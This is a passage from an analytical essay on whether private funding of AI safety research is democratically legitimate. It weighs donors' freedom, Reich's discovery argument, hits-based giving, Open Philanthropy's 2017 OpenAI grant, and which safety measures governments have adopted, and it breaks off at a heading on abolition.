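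Work on present harms may also reduce catastrophic risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's systems can make other threats to humanity worse. A society that can't agree on basic facts, for example, would find it harder to respond to a pandemic. On that view, paying for some work on misinformation would serve a safety funder's own goals. Some organisations already campaign on both. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, brings together more than fifty groups that want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair".

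The critics answer that the tools serve both purposes only if someone designs them to. Silva points out that most AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It makes developers report incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, but not a hiring model that unfairly rejects Black applicants. The EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems does cover breaches of fundamental rights, so legislators can write one reporting system for both kinds of harm. That duty is among the European rules the Commission wanted to delay.

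The two agendas conflict more deeply over licensing and secrecy. Requiring a licence to build advanced AI might keep dangerous models out of careless hands, but Raji told Politico that it would also entrench the largest companies, which critics focused on present harms want to weaken. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has received Open Philanthropy grants, circulated a licensing proposal and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said he asked for this because the document wasn't final. Venkatasubramanian, speaking about the funders' influence in general, complained that "It's all kind of hidden".

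Some secrecy is hard to avoid in work on catastrophic risk, since publishing exactly how a model helped testers design a pathogen would help terrorists too. But when an algorithm turns someone down for a job or a loan, that person can't challenge the decision without seeing how the system made it. A testing law could keep results about catastrophic risks confidential and require the publication of results about hiring and lending, but companies would have an incentive to claim that as many results as possible were too dangerous to publish.

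## The defence from donors' freedom and from the people voters leave out

Critics of AI safety funders think other people have some claim on how donors use their money, because taxpayers subsidise the donations, citizens have to live with the power they bring, and people AI already harms may need the money more. Defenders reply that donors may follow their own consciences, that voters neglect many of the people donors help, and that an undemocratic decision can be right when a democratic one would go badly wrong. They developed these replies mostly with malaria, poverty and farm animals in mind, and some apply better than others to AI catastrophe.

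### Giving as an ordinary freedom

Berger came to philanthropy by asking what he personally owed to other people. He told the Asterisk audience that he had met Peter Singer in college and then gone to GiveWell, where he advised people who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He thinks a billion-dollar gift expresses the giver's values just as those smaller gifts do. Reich starts instead from the place of great wealth in a democracy, and Berger said the resulting view of the state can seem "almost imperial", as though everything needed public justification. Someone who gives $500 to a cause the neighbours think foolish doesn't have to persuade them first. Berger thinks that requiring large donors to persuade others first leaves too little room for private conscience.

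Philanthropy Roundtable goes further and rejects Reich's question of what role foundations ought to play. It argues that this question is the wrong place to start in a country where the law allows whatever it doesn't forbid.

Other defenders value the freedom to give because it protects people from the government. Olson (2026), in *The Freedom to Give Helps Protect Everyone's Liberty*, describes a panel at the libertarian Cato Institute a year after President Trump vowed to revoke Harvard's tax exemption. The speakers included Lawson Bader, the head of DonorsTrust, which serves right-of-centre donors, and the president of the MacArthur Foundation, which supports many progressive causes. Bader said that a free society rests on "independent sources of power", since people who lose favour with the government need support from somewhere else. He also worried about politicians of both parties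 who demand donor lists. His worry is a serious objection to the stricter disclosure rules that critics of donor-advised funds want, because a hostile official could use the lists to choose targets.

AI safety researchers have reason to want such independence. A government in a hurry to build advanced AI could cancel grants to scientists who kept finding dangers in it, and a private funder could pay for their research instead. But Bader's defence is in tension with Berger's, because Bader values large gifts as a special exercise of power and Berger plays down the idea that they are one. If donors are strong enough to check a government, the public has good reason to watch them too.

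### What the freedom doesn't include

Reich accepts that donors act on their moral convictions, but at the debate he asked why this should entitle them to "tax subsidies, donor protection, perpetuity, and limited accountability". People could give all their money away without any of these. Inside Philanthropy's *"Impossible to Justify." A Political Scientist Takes on American Philanthropy* quotes his point that laws partly determine whether, when, to whom and how much people give. Philanthropy Roundtable's presumption of liberty therefore covers giving money away, but it doesn't obviously cover a foundation that can last forever and owes its legal form to the state.

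Foundations also face little outside pressure. Reich noted in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy* that no competitor can put a foundation out of business, and that more than 90% of the roughly 100,000 private US foundations had no website.

These answers have limited force against private funding of AI safety research. Donors who expect powerful AI within a few years have little need for a perpetual foundation. If Moskovitz and Tuna also gave up every tax break and paid Redwood Research from an ordinary bank account, Reich would still want to examine the influence this gave them. But it is hard to see what would justify stopping them, since nobody would have to take the money or use the results.

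But the same freedom also protects their opponents. A donor who thinks the danger is imaginary may fund research meant to show that, or fund faster AI development. Berger's argument supports AI safety funders' right to spend their money on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that they are spending it well.

### People who cannot vote

Berger's other argument is that donors can help people who have no vote. Coefficient Giving supports work on malaria vaccines, and the people these vaccines would save don't vote in American elections. They have no representative who could press the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, to put malaria ahead of cancer, and they are too poor to attract much investment from drug companies. Berger pointed out that this would be true even if American democracy worked perfectly. He made similar claims about farm animals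 and about people who would move to a city if it built more homes but can't vote for its council until they live there.

In *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, O'Keefe imagines letting Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates and Warren Buffett vote on where his donations should go. This would not be democratic, because three billionaires don't represent Americans. But Americans don't represent humanity either. They are unusually rich and powerful, and they tend to favour themselves, with only about 1.2% of government spending going to foreign aid when O'Keefe wrote. He concludes that giving Congress control of the money would be more democratic than giving it to the three billionaires, but only by degree. If electorate size were what mattered, critics should want American donors to send their money to the government of India.

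A commenter replied that critics want decisions to be governed by the communities they affect, not by the largest possible electorate. In education, that means parents, students and teachers. O'Keefe answered that communities can neglect their own minorities, so their approval should count as one consideration among several. For an AI catastrophe, the affected community is everyone alive, and no elected body represents it.

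O'Keefe is right that a national electorate leaves people out, but how many it leaves out still matters. Congress answers to a country of more than 300 million people, while Good Ventures answers to one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. People abroad did not choose the couple to speak for them either. A donor who acts on behalf of people without a vote also decides which of them to help and what they need.

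Reich conceded part of the point, saying his framework was "not immediately portable" to global giving. There is no global state, let alone a democratic one. He still called humanitarian aid a worthy Band-Aid, because lasting solutions need a working government in the country concerned. So the case for making donors submit to their fellow citizens is much weaker when they fund malaria work than when they fund American schools.

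Elections may also treat non-voters better than O'Keefe's figures suggest. *Democracy and Altruism (Toward Non-Voters)* (2020) describes a 2014 experiment by Hauser and colleagues in which successive groups of players, standing in for generations, drew on a shared resource. When each player decided alone how much to take, a greedy minority usually left nothing for later groups. When the players voted on how much everyone could take, the groups preserved the resource. Voting allowed the generous majority to restrain the rest, and it reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did too.

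A laboratory game with small stakes is weak evidence about national politics. Still, a donor resembles a generous player in the first version of the game, who can take less but can't make others take less. If a few reckless companies are the main source of danger from AI, research grants won't restrain them, but a law that voters support might.

### Living voters and the risk from AI

People in Kenya or Brazil have no vote on how the United States regulates its AI companies, although a catastrophe that began there could kill them. AI safety resembles malaria in this respect. But when Gallup polled people around the world, they most often named the economy as their country's main problem, so a donor who funds AI safety for their sake is relying on a judgement about their interests rather than a request from them.

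American voters would die in the same catastrophe, and they can speak for themselves. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study threats to human survival, that voters who know they might die are unlikely to tolerate dangers that could kill much of the electorate.

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, estimate how much protection would be worth to people alive now. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, so this is a case from within the funders' own circle. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then runs as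 follows:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying falls by at least five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
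5. About 80% of the years of American life saved would belong to people who are already alive, and their share, about $517 billion, is more than the package costs.

On these figures, American voters should want the programme out of self-interest, even if they care nothing for foreigners or future generations. That weakens the missing-voters argument for AI safety, because the spending would protect voters too. Shulman and Thornley think voters and politicians neglect the problem because many people don't know about the risk, and because anyone who campaigns against it takes on a large burden for a tiny share of the benefit. A donor can help with both problems. But these beneficiaries can vote, so they need information and organisation more than they need a representative.

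Future generations can't vote or answer a poll, and extinction would prevent them from existing. Longtermists, who give great weight to how the distant future turns out, often make this their main argument. Shulman and Thornley warn that it would justify too much. If losing those generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly. It might cut Social Security and medical care, raise taxes, and pay for sealed colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would reject a government that did this.

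Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists ask governments to spend no more than living citizens would be willing to pay, for moral reasons as well as for their own safety. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges that would help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. People may also be open to persuasion. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but 50% did so when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

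### When undemocratic decisions prevent grave errors

A bolder defence is that large gifts are undemocratic but that this does not always count against them. The philosopher John Halstead bases it on a principle he calls high-stakes instrumentalism. Under this principle, if every procedure in one feasible set would actually produce high-stakes errors and the procedures in another feasible set would not, a society ought to use one from the second set because of the results. For Halstead, a high-stakes error is an outcome that is severely unjust whatever procedure led to it, as genocide would be even if a majority had voted for it.

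The principle doesn't automatically favour experts or billionaires. If a dictator would make the grave error and an elected parliament wouldn't, the principle requires choosing the parliament. If both a democratic and an undemocratic procedure would avoid the error, it gives no reason to prefer either.

Halstead argues that almost all democratic theorists already accept the principle, including those who think political equality matters for its own sake, but he doesn't try to prove it. He cites Joshua Cohen, who holds that political equality normally overrides other considerations but not the most fundamental requirements of justice. Thomas Christiano judges democratic institutions partly by whether they protect democracy itself, liberal rights and an economic minimum. Christiano thinks reasonable people disagree about what justice requires beyond these protections, so everyone should have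 an equal say in deciding it. On Halstead's reading, both philosophers allow undemocratic procedures when nothing else would prevent severe injustice, as when a court protects a minority's basic rights from the majority.

Halstead applies this to Gates. He expects that if American voters controlled Gates's charitable money, they would spend some of it on farm subsidies, wars and income support for people in rich countries, and far less on vaccines for people in poor ones. He considers rich democracies' neglect of extreme poverty a severe injustice, so he concludes that these theorists should accept Gates's control and even regard such giving as morally required. He extends the conclusion to Open Philanthropy's work on global health, pandemics and factory farming, but not to donors who pay for concert halls at their old universities or to the Koch brothers' efforts to cast doubt on climate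 science.

A reader of Halstead's argument wondered whether these theorists meant only injustices within a single country. Halstead replied that most of them recognise some duties to the very poor abroad. AI safety funders can avoid this dispute, because an AI catastrophe would kill their fellow citizens too.

They have more trouble with the threshold. Halstead admits that theorists define high-stakes errors only vaguely. Human extinction would pass any plausible threshold, but voters who decline to fund AI safety are only accepting some chance of it, while Halstead's definition concerns errors that a procedure would actually produce. His main examples, such as long prison sentences for selling drugs and pigs in cages too small to move in, are injustices that have already happened. Replying to another reader, he acknowledged that rights-based theories give little guidance on how to weigh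 a 10% chance of violating a right.

Halstead's principle also requires the undemocratic procedure to avoid the error. Vaccines plainly save lives, but nobody knows whether private grants will keep advanced AI under control. If the grants fail, both procedures lead to catastrophe, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either. A defender could revise it to favour whichever procedure makes a grave error less likely. That seems sensible, but the revised principle is much stronger than the one Halstead finds in Cohen and Christiano, since it could justify setting aside political equality for a tiny reduction in risk.

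A more democratic method might also avoid the same error. Another reader suggested that a law could reserve a fund for global health and let voters decide how to spend it. A legislature could likewise set up a public agency for AI safety research. Voters might well support one, since large majorities in recent polls want independent safety standards and slower development. If the agency would prevent the catastrophe as reliably as Coefficient Giving, Halstead's principle gives no reason to prefer Coefficient Giving.

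### A donor at 10% and a public at 0.1%

Someone also has to decide that the voters are making a grave error. Suppose a donor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%, as the philosopher Toby Ord does, while the public puts it at 0.1%. Suppose also that a research programme would cost $10 billion over ten years and remove 1% of that decade's risk. The table applies Shulman and Thornley's method to both estimates, spreading the risk evenly over the century and counting only American deaths.

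| | Donor's estimate | Public's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe this century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance this decade | about 1.05% | about 0.01% |
| American lives the programme saves, on average | about 19,000 | about 180 |
| Value of those lives after discounting | about $68 billion | about $0.65 billion |
| Cost | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The donor thinks a programme is worth nearly seven times its cost and that refusing it would be a terrible mistake, while the public thinks it returns less than seven cents on the dollar. Both could accept high-stakes instrumentalism and still disagree about whether refusing the programme is an error. The principle supports the donor only if the donor's estimate is the right one to use, which is the point in dispute. The record of past donors who proved right about neglected problems doesn't settle the dispute either, since nobody could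 be sure at the time that they were right.

Even the public's lower estimate, a 0.1% chance of losing 5 billion people, amounts to 5 million deaths on average. With that estimate, the programme would justify its cost if it removed about 15% of the risk instead of 1%. The two sides could therefore agree to fund it if they thought the research effective enough, even though their estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold. Experts' rankings of risks often leave out how effective such work would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, asked how severe various risks were but not how well anyone could reduce them. The specialists also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

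That disagreement makes it hard to let experts settle the matter. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the odds can't be determined scientifically, and that some people who give a number for "doom" mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, put it at about 2%. Of the specialists in the tournament, 42% had been to effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists aren't necessarily wrong, since people who think AI is dangerous have good reason to study it, but a donor who defers to them is relying on a group that already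 shares much of the donor's outlook.

The public's estimate is no firmer. When the institute surveyed people about existential risk, the median answer was 5% with one wording of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the team wrote that the size of the effect surprised them all. The 0.1% in the example is therefore an assumption, and a real donor can't know how far the public's considered view differs from their own.

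Cremer and Kemp conclude that ordinary citizens should help decide which risks to take. They argue that estimates of speculative dangers partly express researchers' own preferences and imagination, and that large, varied groups make better judgements than small, uniform ones. Part of their case is out of date, because in 2021 they could describe the danger from AI as coming from a kind of system that nobody had built. Their claim about large groups also fails if most voters make the same mistakes. But how much danger to accept for AI's benefits is partly a question of values, and expertise in machine learning doesn't give anyone the right to answer it for other people.

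### Spending money and making rules

When donors spend their own money, nobody has to settle whose estimate of the risk is right. A donor can pay for research on the assumption that the risk is 10%, while voters set public budgets on the assumption that it is 0.1%. If the donor is wrong, the donor bears most of the cost, though taxpayers lose some revenue and other fields may lose some researchers. The research might still help save the voters if they are the ones who are wrong. Berger's appeal to freedom is strongest in this case, and it doesn't depend on the donor knowing better than the public.

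A law is different because everyone must live under a single rule. A strict licensing system for advanced AI would bind developers who think the danger is tiny and affect patients who would rather have new medicines sooner. A donor's freedom to act on a private estimate of the danger can't justify imposing that estimate on them. A donor who openly persuades legislators doesn't need Halstead's principle, because elected representatives still make the decision, although citizens without money can fairly complain that the donor is heard more than they are. A donor who tried to impose a rule by bypassing the voters would need the principle, and would also be the one judging whether the voters were making a grave error.

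Cremer and Kemp give historical reasons to distrust that kind of exception. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became a basis for lasting surveillance. Fear of sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. A study they cite found that natural disasters killed more people where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They worry that the threat of extinction could be used to excuse much more extreme measures, and point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some future technologies might require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth.

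All of these examples involve state powers. A grant for alignment research doesn't suspend anyone's rights, so the examples are objections to what a funder might ask a government to do, not to funding research.

Shulman and Thornley's proposal would limit those requests. They want longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, to seeking only policies that pass a cost-benefit test based on what living citizens would pay for. One reason is respect for other people's preferences. Another is that citizens who fear that longtermists would sacrifice them to the distant future will try to keep longtermists out of power, which would leave both groups worse off. An AI safety funder could adopt the same rule for its political work and still spend its own money on research that voters wouldn't support.

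But the rule determines only whose values count, not whose probability estimates to use. The $10 billion programme passes the test at a probability of 10% and fails it at 0.1%, even though both calculations put the same value on a life. A funder that followed the rule would still have to convince voters, or the officials they elect, that the danger was large enough to justify the cost.

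## The defence of philanthropy as a source of risky experiments

Donors may not need to convince voters before they spend, so long as voters can judge the results. Reich criticises large foundations, but he thinks they can earn a place in a democracy by paying for long experiments that the public may later adopt or reject. AI safety funders defend risky spending with what Coefficient Giving calls hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes justify the whole. Both approaches let a donor support an idea that most people think foolish, but Reich's leaves the final judgment of that idea to the public, while hits-based giving leaves it to the funder.

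### Reich's two arguments

Reich made both arguments in a 2013 essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). The pluralism argument is that foundations weaken "government orthodoxy" because they let someone other than the state decide which public goods to provide. Legislatures mostly fund what majorities want, so donors with unusual interests can supply things that only a minority values.

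Reich is ambivalent about this argument because ordinary citizens' donations also support minority causes. In her reply for Boston Review, Saunders-Hastings also questioned whether government orthodoxy under-represents the views of the rich. If politicians already listen to wealthy people more than to others, foundations give the same people a second way to get what they want. In AI safety, where most of the money has come from one couple, philanthropy has added one alternative to the government's view rather than many.

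Reich prefers the discovery argument, which has four steps:

1. Businesses need profits fairly soon, and elected officials need results before the next election.
2. Both therefore neglect experiments that may take decades or will probably fail.
3. Foundations have no shareholders or voters to satisfy, so they can pay for such experiments.
4. When an experiment works, the foundation presents the evidence to the public, which decides whether to adopt it, often through a legislature.

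A reviewer of *Just Giving* suggests that philanthropy could fund risky experiments such as climate technologies that neither companies nor governments would develop. In *Rob Reich Responds*, Reich draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy is better than its rivals partly because it can experiment with solutions to social problems. He cites Carnegie's libraries, which local governments were free to refuse, as a historical example.

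The third step depends on foundations being unaccountable, and the fourth makes that acceptable to Reich. At the Asterisk debate, he said that philanthropy should "audition" for legitimacy, with the donor as a humble petitioner to government. His practical reason for the fourth step was that even the richest donor can't provide a successful programme to everyone forever.

Many defenders of philanthropy stop before the fourth step, public adoption. When Berger summarised Reich's book at the debate, he mentioned experiments and long time horizons but not adoption. He then extended the argument to any public good that governments and markets neglect. Without the fourth step, the argument shows only that unaccountable money can be useful, and it gives citizens no say in what happens next.

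In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich wrote that he did not know whether foundations were really running bold experiments. He also accepted that a democracy can experiment in other ways, for example by letting states try different policies or by funding research through public agencies. But he thought foundations were safer than such agencies from political interference, citing a Senate vote to end nearly all political science funding from the National Science Foundation, and that they cost the public less because most of their money is private. Neither advantage requires rich donors, though, since thousands of people could pool small gifts to pay for an experiment.

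### Karnofsky's case for backing likely failures

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out hits-based giving in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, which he then led. He was willing to fund work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the possible benefit was large enough. He reasoned that strong evidence usually exists only for ideas that others have already explored and funded, so a donor who insists on it will miss most neglected opportunities. He thought requiring expert consensus would create the same problem. He would have worried if no experts agreed with him, but he was prepared to side with a minority of them. He also didn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because staff who had to do so might avoid good ideas that were hard to explain.

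He acknowledged that outsiders would often think the funder overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk they would be right. His evidence included famous successes, such as the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, but he conceded that such a list could hide many failures.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* is a more cautious version of the same idea. Staff still don't require strong evidence or consensus, but they won't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. They also suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose a safer grant over one they estimate to be better. They count among their disappointments gene-drive research against malaria, which has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives.

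Reich agrees with much of this. At the debate he criticised funders who give a grantee one year to produce measurable results, because this discourages the risky, long-term work that foundations are best placed to support. In 2013 he argued that a foundation worried about its reputation will be less willing to fail.

### What the tenth grant must return

Coefficient Giving illustrates its reasoning with two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so Coefficient Giving would consider them equally promising.

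Suppose a donor has $100 million to spend on ten grants of $10 million each. At the rate in the example, ten safe grants would prevent 5,000 deaths each, or 50,000 in total. If the donor makes ten risky grants instead and nine fail completely, the tenth must prevent 50,000 deaths to do as much good. The table shows how the number of deaths a successful grant must prevent rises as the odds of success fall, assuming that each grant succeeds or fails independently.

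| Chance that each $10 million grant succeeds | Deaths one success must prevent to match the safe grants | Chance that all ten grants fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 35% |
| 2% | 250,000 | 82% |
| 1% | 500,000 | 90% |

At the debate, Berger suggested that perhaps 1% of the bets in a portfolio would produce all of its value, as in the last row. A funder with those odds would need to make far more than ten grants to have a good chance of at least one success.

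The last column also shows that a record of failure is only weak evidence against a funder's judgement. If a funder correctly believes that each grant has a 10% chance of success, all ten will still fail about a third of the time. If the true chance is only 2%, ten failures are about 2.3 times as likely. AI safety grants may not be independent, though. If ten projects all rely on the same mistaken assumption about how advanced AI will work, they may all fail together.

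The payoff is even harder to check than the odds. If an AI catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, a $10 million grant that lowers its probability by one in a million prevents 5,000 deaths on average, the same as the safe grant. Nobody can measure a change that small. A donor who also counts the people who would live in later centuries needs an even smaller change, so almost any grant with a plausible link to extinction will seem worthwhile.

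Reich said at the debate that Coefficient Giving's approach might in some respects have strayed too far from effectiveness, referring to people who apply econometrics to what might happen fifty generations from now. When donors try to make evidence-informed bets about events 300 years away, he said, "let's admit that much of it is guesswork". This is a good reason to distrust calculations that rely on the value of the distant future, but it weakens the overall case for AI safety less, because the funders expect the danger within decades or even years.

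### Who decides whether a bet paid off

Reich judges a grant by whether the public adopts the result, while Karnofsky judges it by how much good the funder thinks it did. These tests can give different results for the grants that Coefficient Giving counts as hits. It was the first major funder of campaigns to let cities build more housing. Elected officials in California and New York City have since passed large zoning reforms, so those grants pass both tests. Its farm animal grantees persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. Coefficient Giving estimates that this improves the lives of over 250 million birds a year, but the campaigns won over companies rather than voters or legislators. It also funded advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, but most of the proposed public funding never came. Coefficient Giving considers that a disappointment,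 and it fails Reich's test too.

Public adoption is an imperfect measure of value, because voters can reject a good idea or adopt a bad one, and some of those affected, such as caged hens, can't vote. But outsiders can at least see whether a legislature has passed a law. To accept the funder's own estimate of a project's value, they have to trust both its forecast of success and its valuation of the result. Karnofsky recognised in 2016 that Open Philanthropy's explanations would not always give people who didn't already trust it enough reason to take its word.

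Coefficient Giving has a partial remedy. Its staff forecast how likely grants are to succeed and track the results. If outsiders could see those figures, they could check whether about one in ten of the grants given a 10% chance of success had succeeded. This check would require many grants and an agreed definition of success. Outsiders would also learn little about payoffs, since a project can meet its stated goals without making a catastrophe less likely.

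### How Coefficient Giving approves a grant

In 2016 every grant recommendation needed the approval of both Tuna and Karnofsky, though Karnofsky hoped to eventually defer to whichever staff member knew most about a cause. He wanted few people involved in each decision because he thought compromise among many people would produce reasonable grants but rarely extraordinary ones.

Coefficient Giving said that by September 2026 its typical AI safety or biosecurity grant needed active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Staff had also dropped some steps, especially for grants they thought were clearly good enough. They approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. The money will help him set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. On its page about hits,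 Coefficient Giving mentions another grant that went from proposal to approval in three days.

Grantmakers have good reasons to move quickly. New organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so money now may be worth more to them than the same amount in two years. Coefficient Giving is also short of staff, and shorter investigations let each grantmaker handle more proposals. If transformative AI is three years away, a six-month review uses a sixth of the time left.

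When grants are made quickly, fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake. Twelve days leaves little time to find informed critics, and the people who decide that a grant is clearly good enough to skip some steps are using the judgement that a longer review would test. Adding reviewers helps less if they all share the same outlook. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that friends and like-minded colleagues would often have the best ideas, so he wouldn't bar them from advising him or seeking grants. He tried to limit the resulting bias by telling decision-makers about personal connections and looking for opposing views, though a fast process may not leave time to find them.

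Fast grants also fit the discovery argument less well than slow ones. Reich values foundations because they can be more patient than politicians. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, it supported a small field that offered no obvious political reward, much as he recommends. A funder that hurries because powerful AI may arrive within a few years is planning on roughly the timescale of an election cycle. It can still do things that a government won't, but it needs a justification other than patience, such as its willingness to fund projects that will probably fail.

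### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes pay for many failures. A venture capitalist whose company fails usually loses no more than the money invested, but a failed grant can do harm far beyond its cost. For example, a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 50,000 deaths and a 5% chance of causing 100,000 has no expected benefit. Coefficient Giving therefore asks how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided. It aims for grants whose worst case is acceptable, but the people who might be harmed have no part in deciding what is acceptable.

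Open Philanthropy's best-known grant of this kind went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) announced $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Staff justified the grant mainly by this influence. They reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. They also expected supporting OpenAI to be good in itself.

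The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. That August, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with. Outsiders would therefore find it harder to spot similar ties behind later grants.

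Some critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk was more valuable to OpenAI than the money.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and she left the board.

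Karnofsky had defended the grant that January in an interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He described his job as finding ten things to try and having nine of them "fail embarrassingly" in case the tenth made up for the rest. He accepted that faster AI progress was bad in that it left less time to prepare, but he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it was probably more concerned about AI risk than whatever company would have taken its place. He said that taking part in its early decisions had been valuable, though he didn't name a decision that the board seat had changed.

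*Stephen Fowler's Shortform* argued that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had been a bad decision from the start. Fowler reasoned that companies rarely give up enormous profits to keep earlier promises, so Open Philanthropy should have expected OpenAI to put progress ahead of safety. Fowler wanted everyone involved in the grant kept away from decisions about AI safety. Several commenters disagreed. One argued that the board seat would have looked much more valuable if Altman's dismissal had lasted. Another thought the mistake was losing the seat, and a third judged that the grant had probably done net harm but had been an excellent bet at the time.

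The third reply may be right, because a good bet can turn out badly. But if a bad result never counts against a funder, and nobody else can check what the odds were beforehand, then no grant can count as a mistake. One test discussed in the same exchange was whether anyone had predicted the problem at the time. Within weeks of the announcement, Hoffman had at least identified one risk, that the grant would lend OpenAI credibility.

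How much harm the grant did depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI had other donors and would probably have found $30 million elsewhere, in which case the money did little to speed up AI. The board seat could still have mattered, as Open Philanthropy intended. But nobody can test how OpenAI would have developed in its early years without Karnofsky on the board, so critics and defenders will probably never agree about the grant's effects.

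The grant also fits Reich's model badly. It gave a private funder a part in governing a private laboratory, and it produced no experiment for the public to adopt or reject. In the 2013 exchange in Boston Review, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin had warned that foundations compromise grantees' independence by, for example, claiming seats on their boards. Reich agreed with her proposal to discourage this through modest changes in how foundations govern themselves.

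### Which AI safety work the public has adopted

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities has come closest to passing Reich's test. In 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced a similar body. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Elected officials made each of these decisions and can reverse them. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name and gave it more work on national security and competitiveness.

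AI safety funders deserve only part of the credit, because companies and university researchers also developed ways to test models. Funders paid some of the experts who urged governments to act, so the public wasn't judging the idea entirely independently. But these measures show that an idea from a small field can win public support.

Governments have rejected other proposals or passed them only in a changed form. Congress has not adopted licensing for advanced AI. California's SB 53 is narrower than the vetoed SB 1047 and relies more on disclosure. Reich thinks donors' ideas should be treated in roughly this way, with officials free to refuse them or ask for something else.

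It is less clear whether alignment research fits this defence. The British and American governments now fund some of it, so they have accepted that the problem deserves public money, but they haven't endorsed any particular solution. AI companies can adopt a method without anyone else's approval. Reich allows that a successful experiment may spread through the market, but voters then have no say unless a regulator requires or forbids the method. The newest large grants, to Resolution and to Tsimerman's institute, are too recent to have produced anything a government could adopt.

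The evidence may never be as clear as Reich would like. A foundation that pilots a school programme can show a legislature how much the pupils learned, but an AI safety funder can't show that its grants prevented a catastrophe. It can offer only indirect evidence, such as a monitoring method's success at catching misbehaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Legislators would then have to decide whether the method would also work on much more capable systems, and they would have only a few years to decide if the funders are right about how soon those systems are coming.

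## What the history of donors ahead of public opinion shows

Nobody can show in advance that AI safety grants will prevent a catastrophe, so a defender of the funders may appeal to history, but the historical record is mixed. Rich men paid for the campaign against slavery while mobs were attacking abolitionists, and an heiress paid for the development of the contraceptive pill when the US government would not support it. A defender could argue that those donors had better judgment than the politicians of their day, and that Moskovitz and Tuna might too. But other donors, just as confident, paid for the movement that promoted compulsory sterilisation.

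### Abolition

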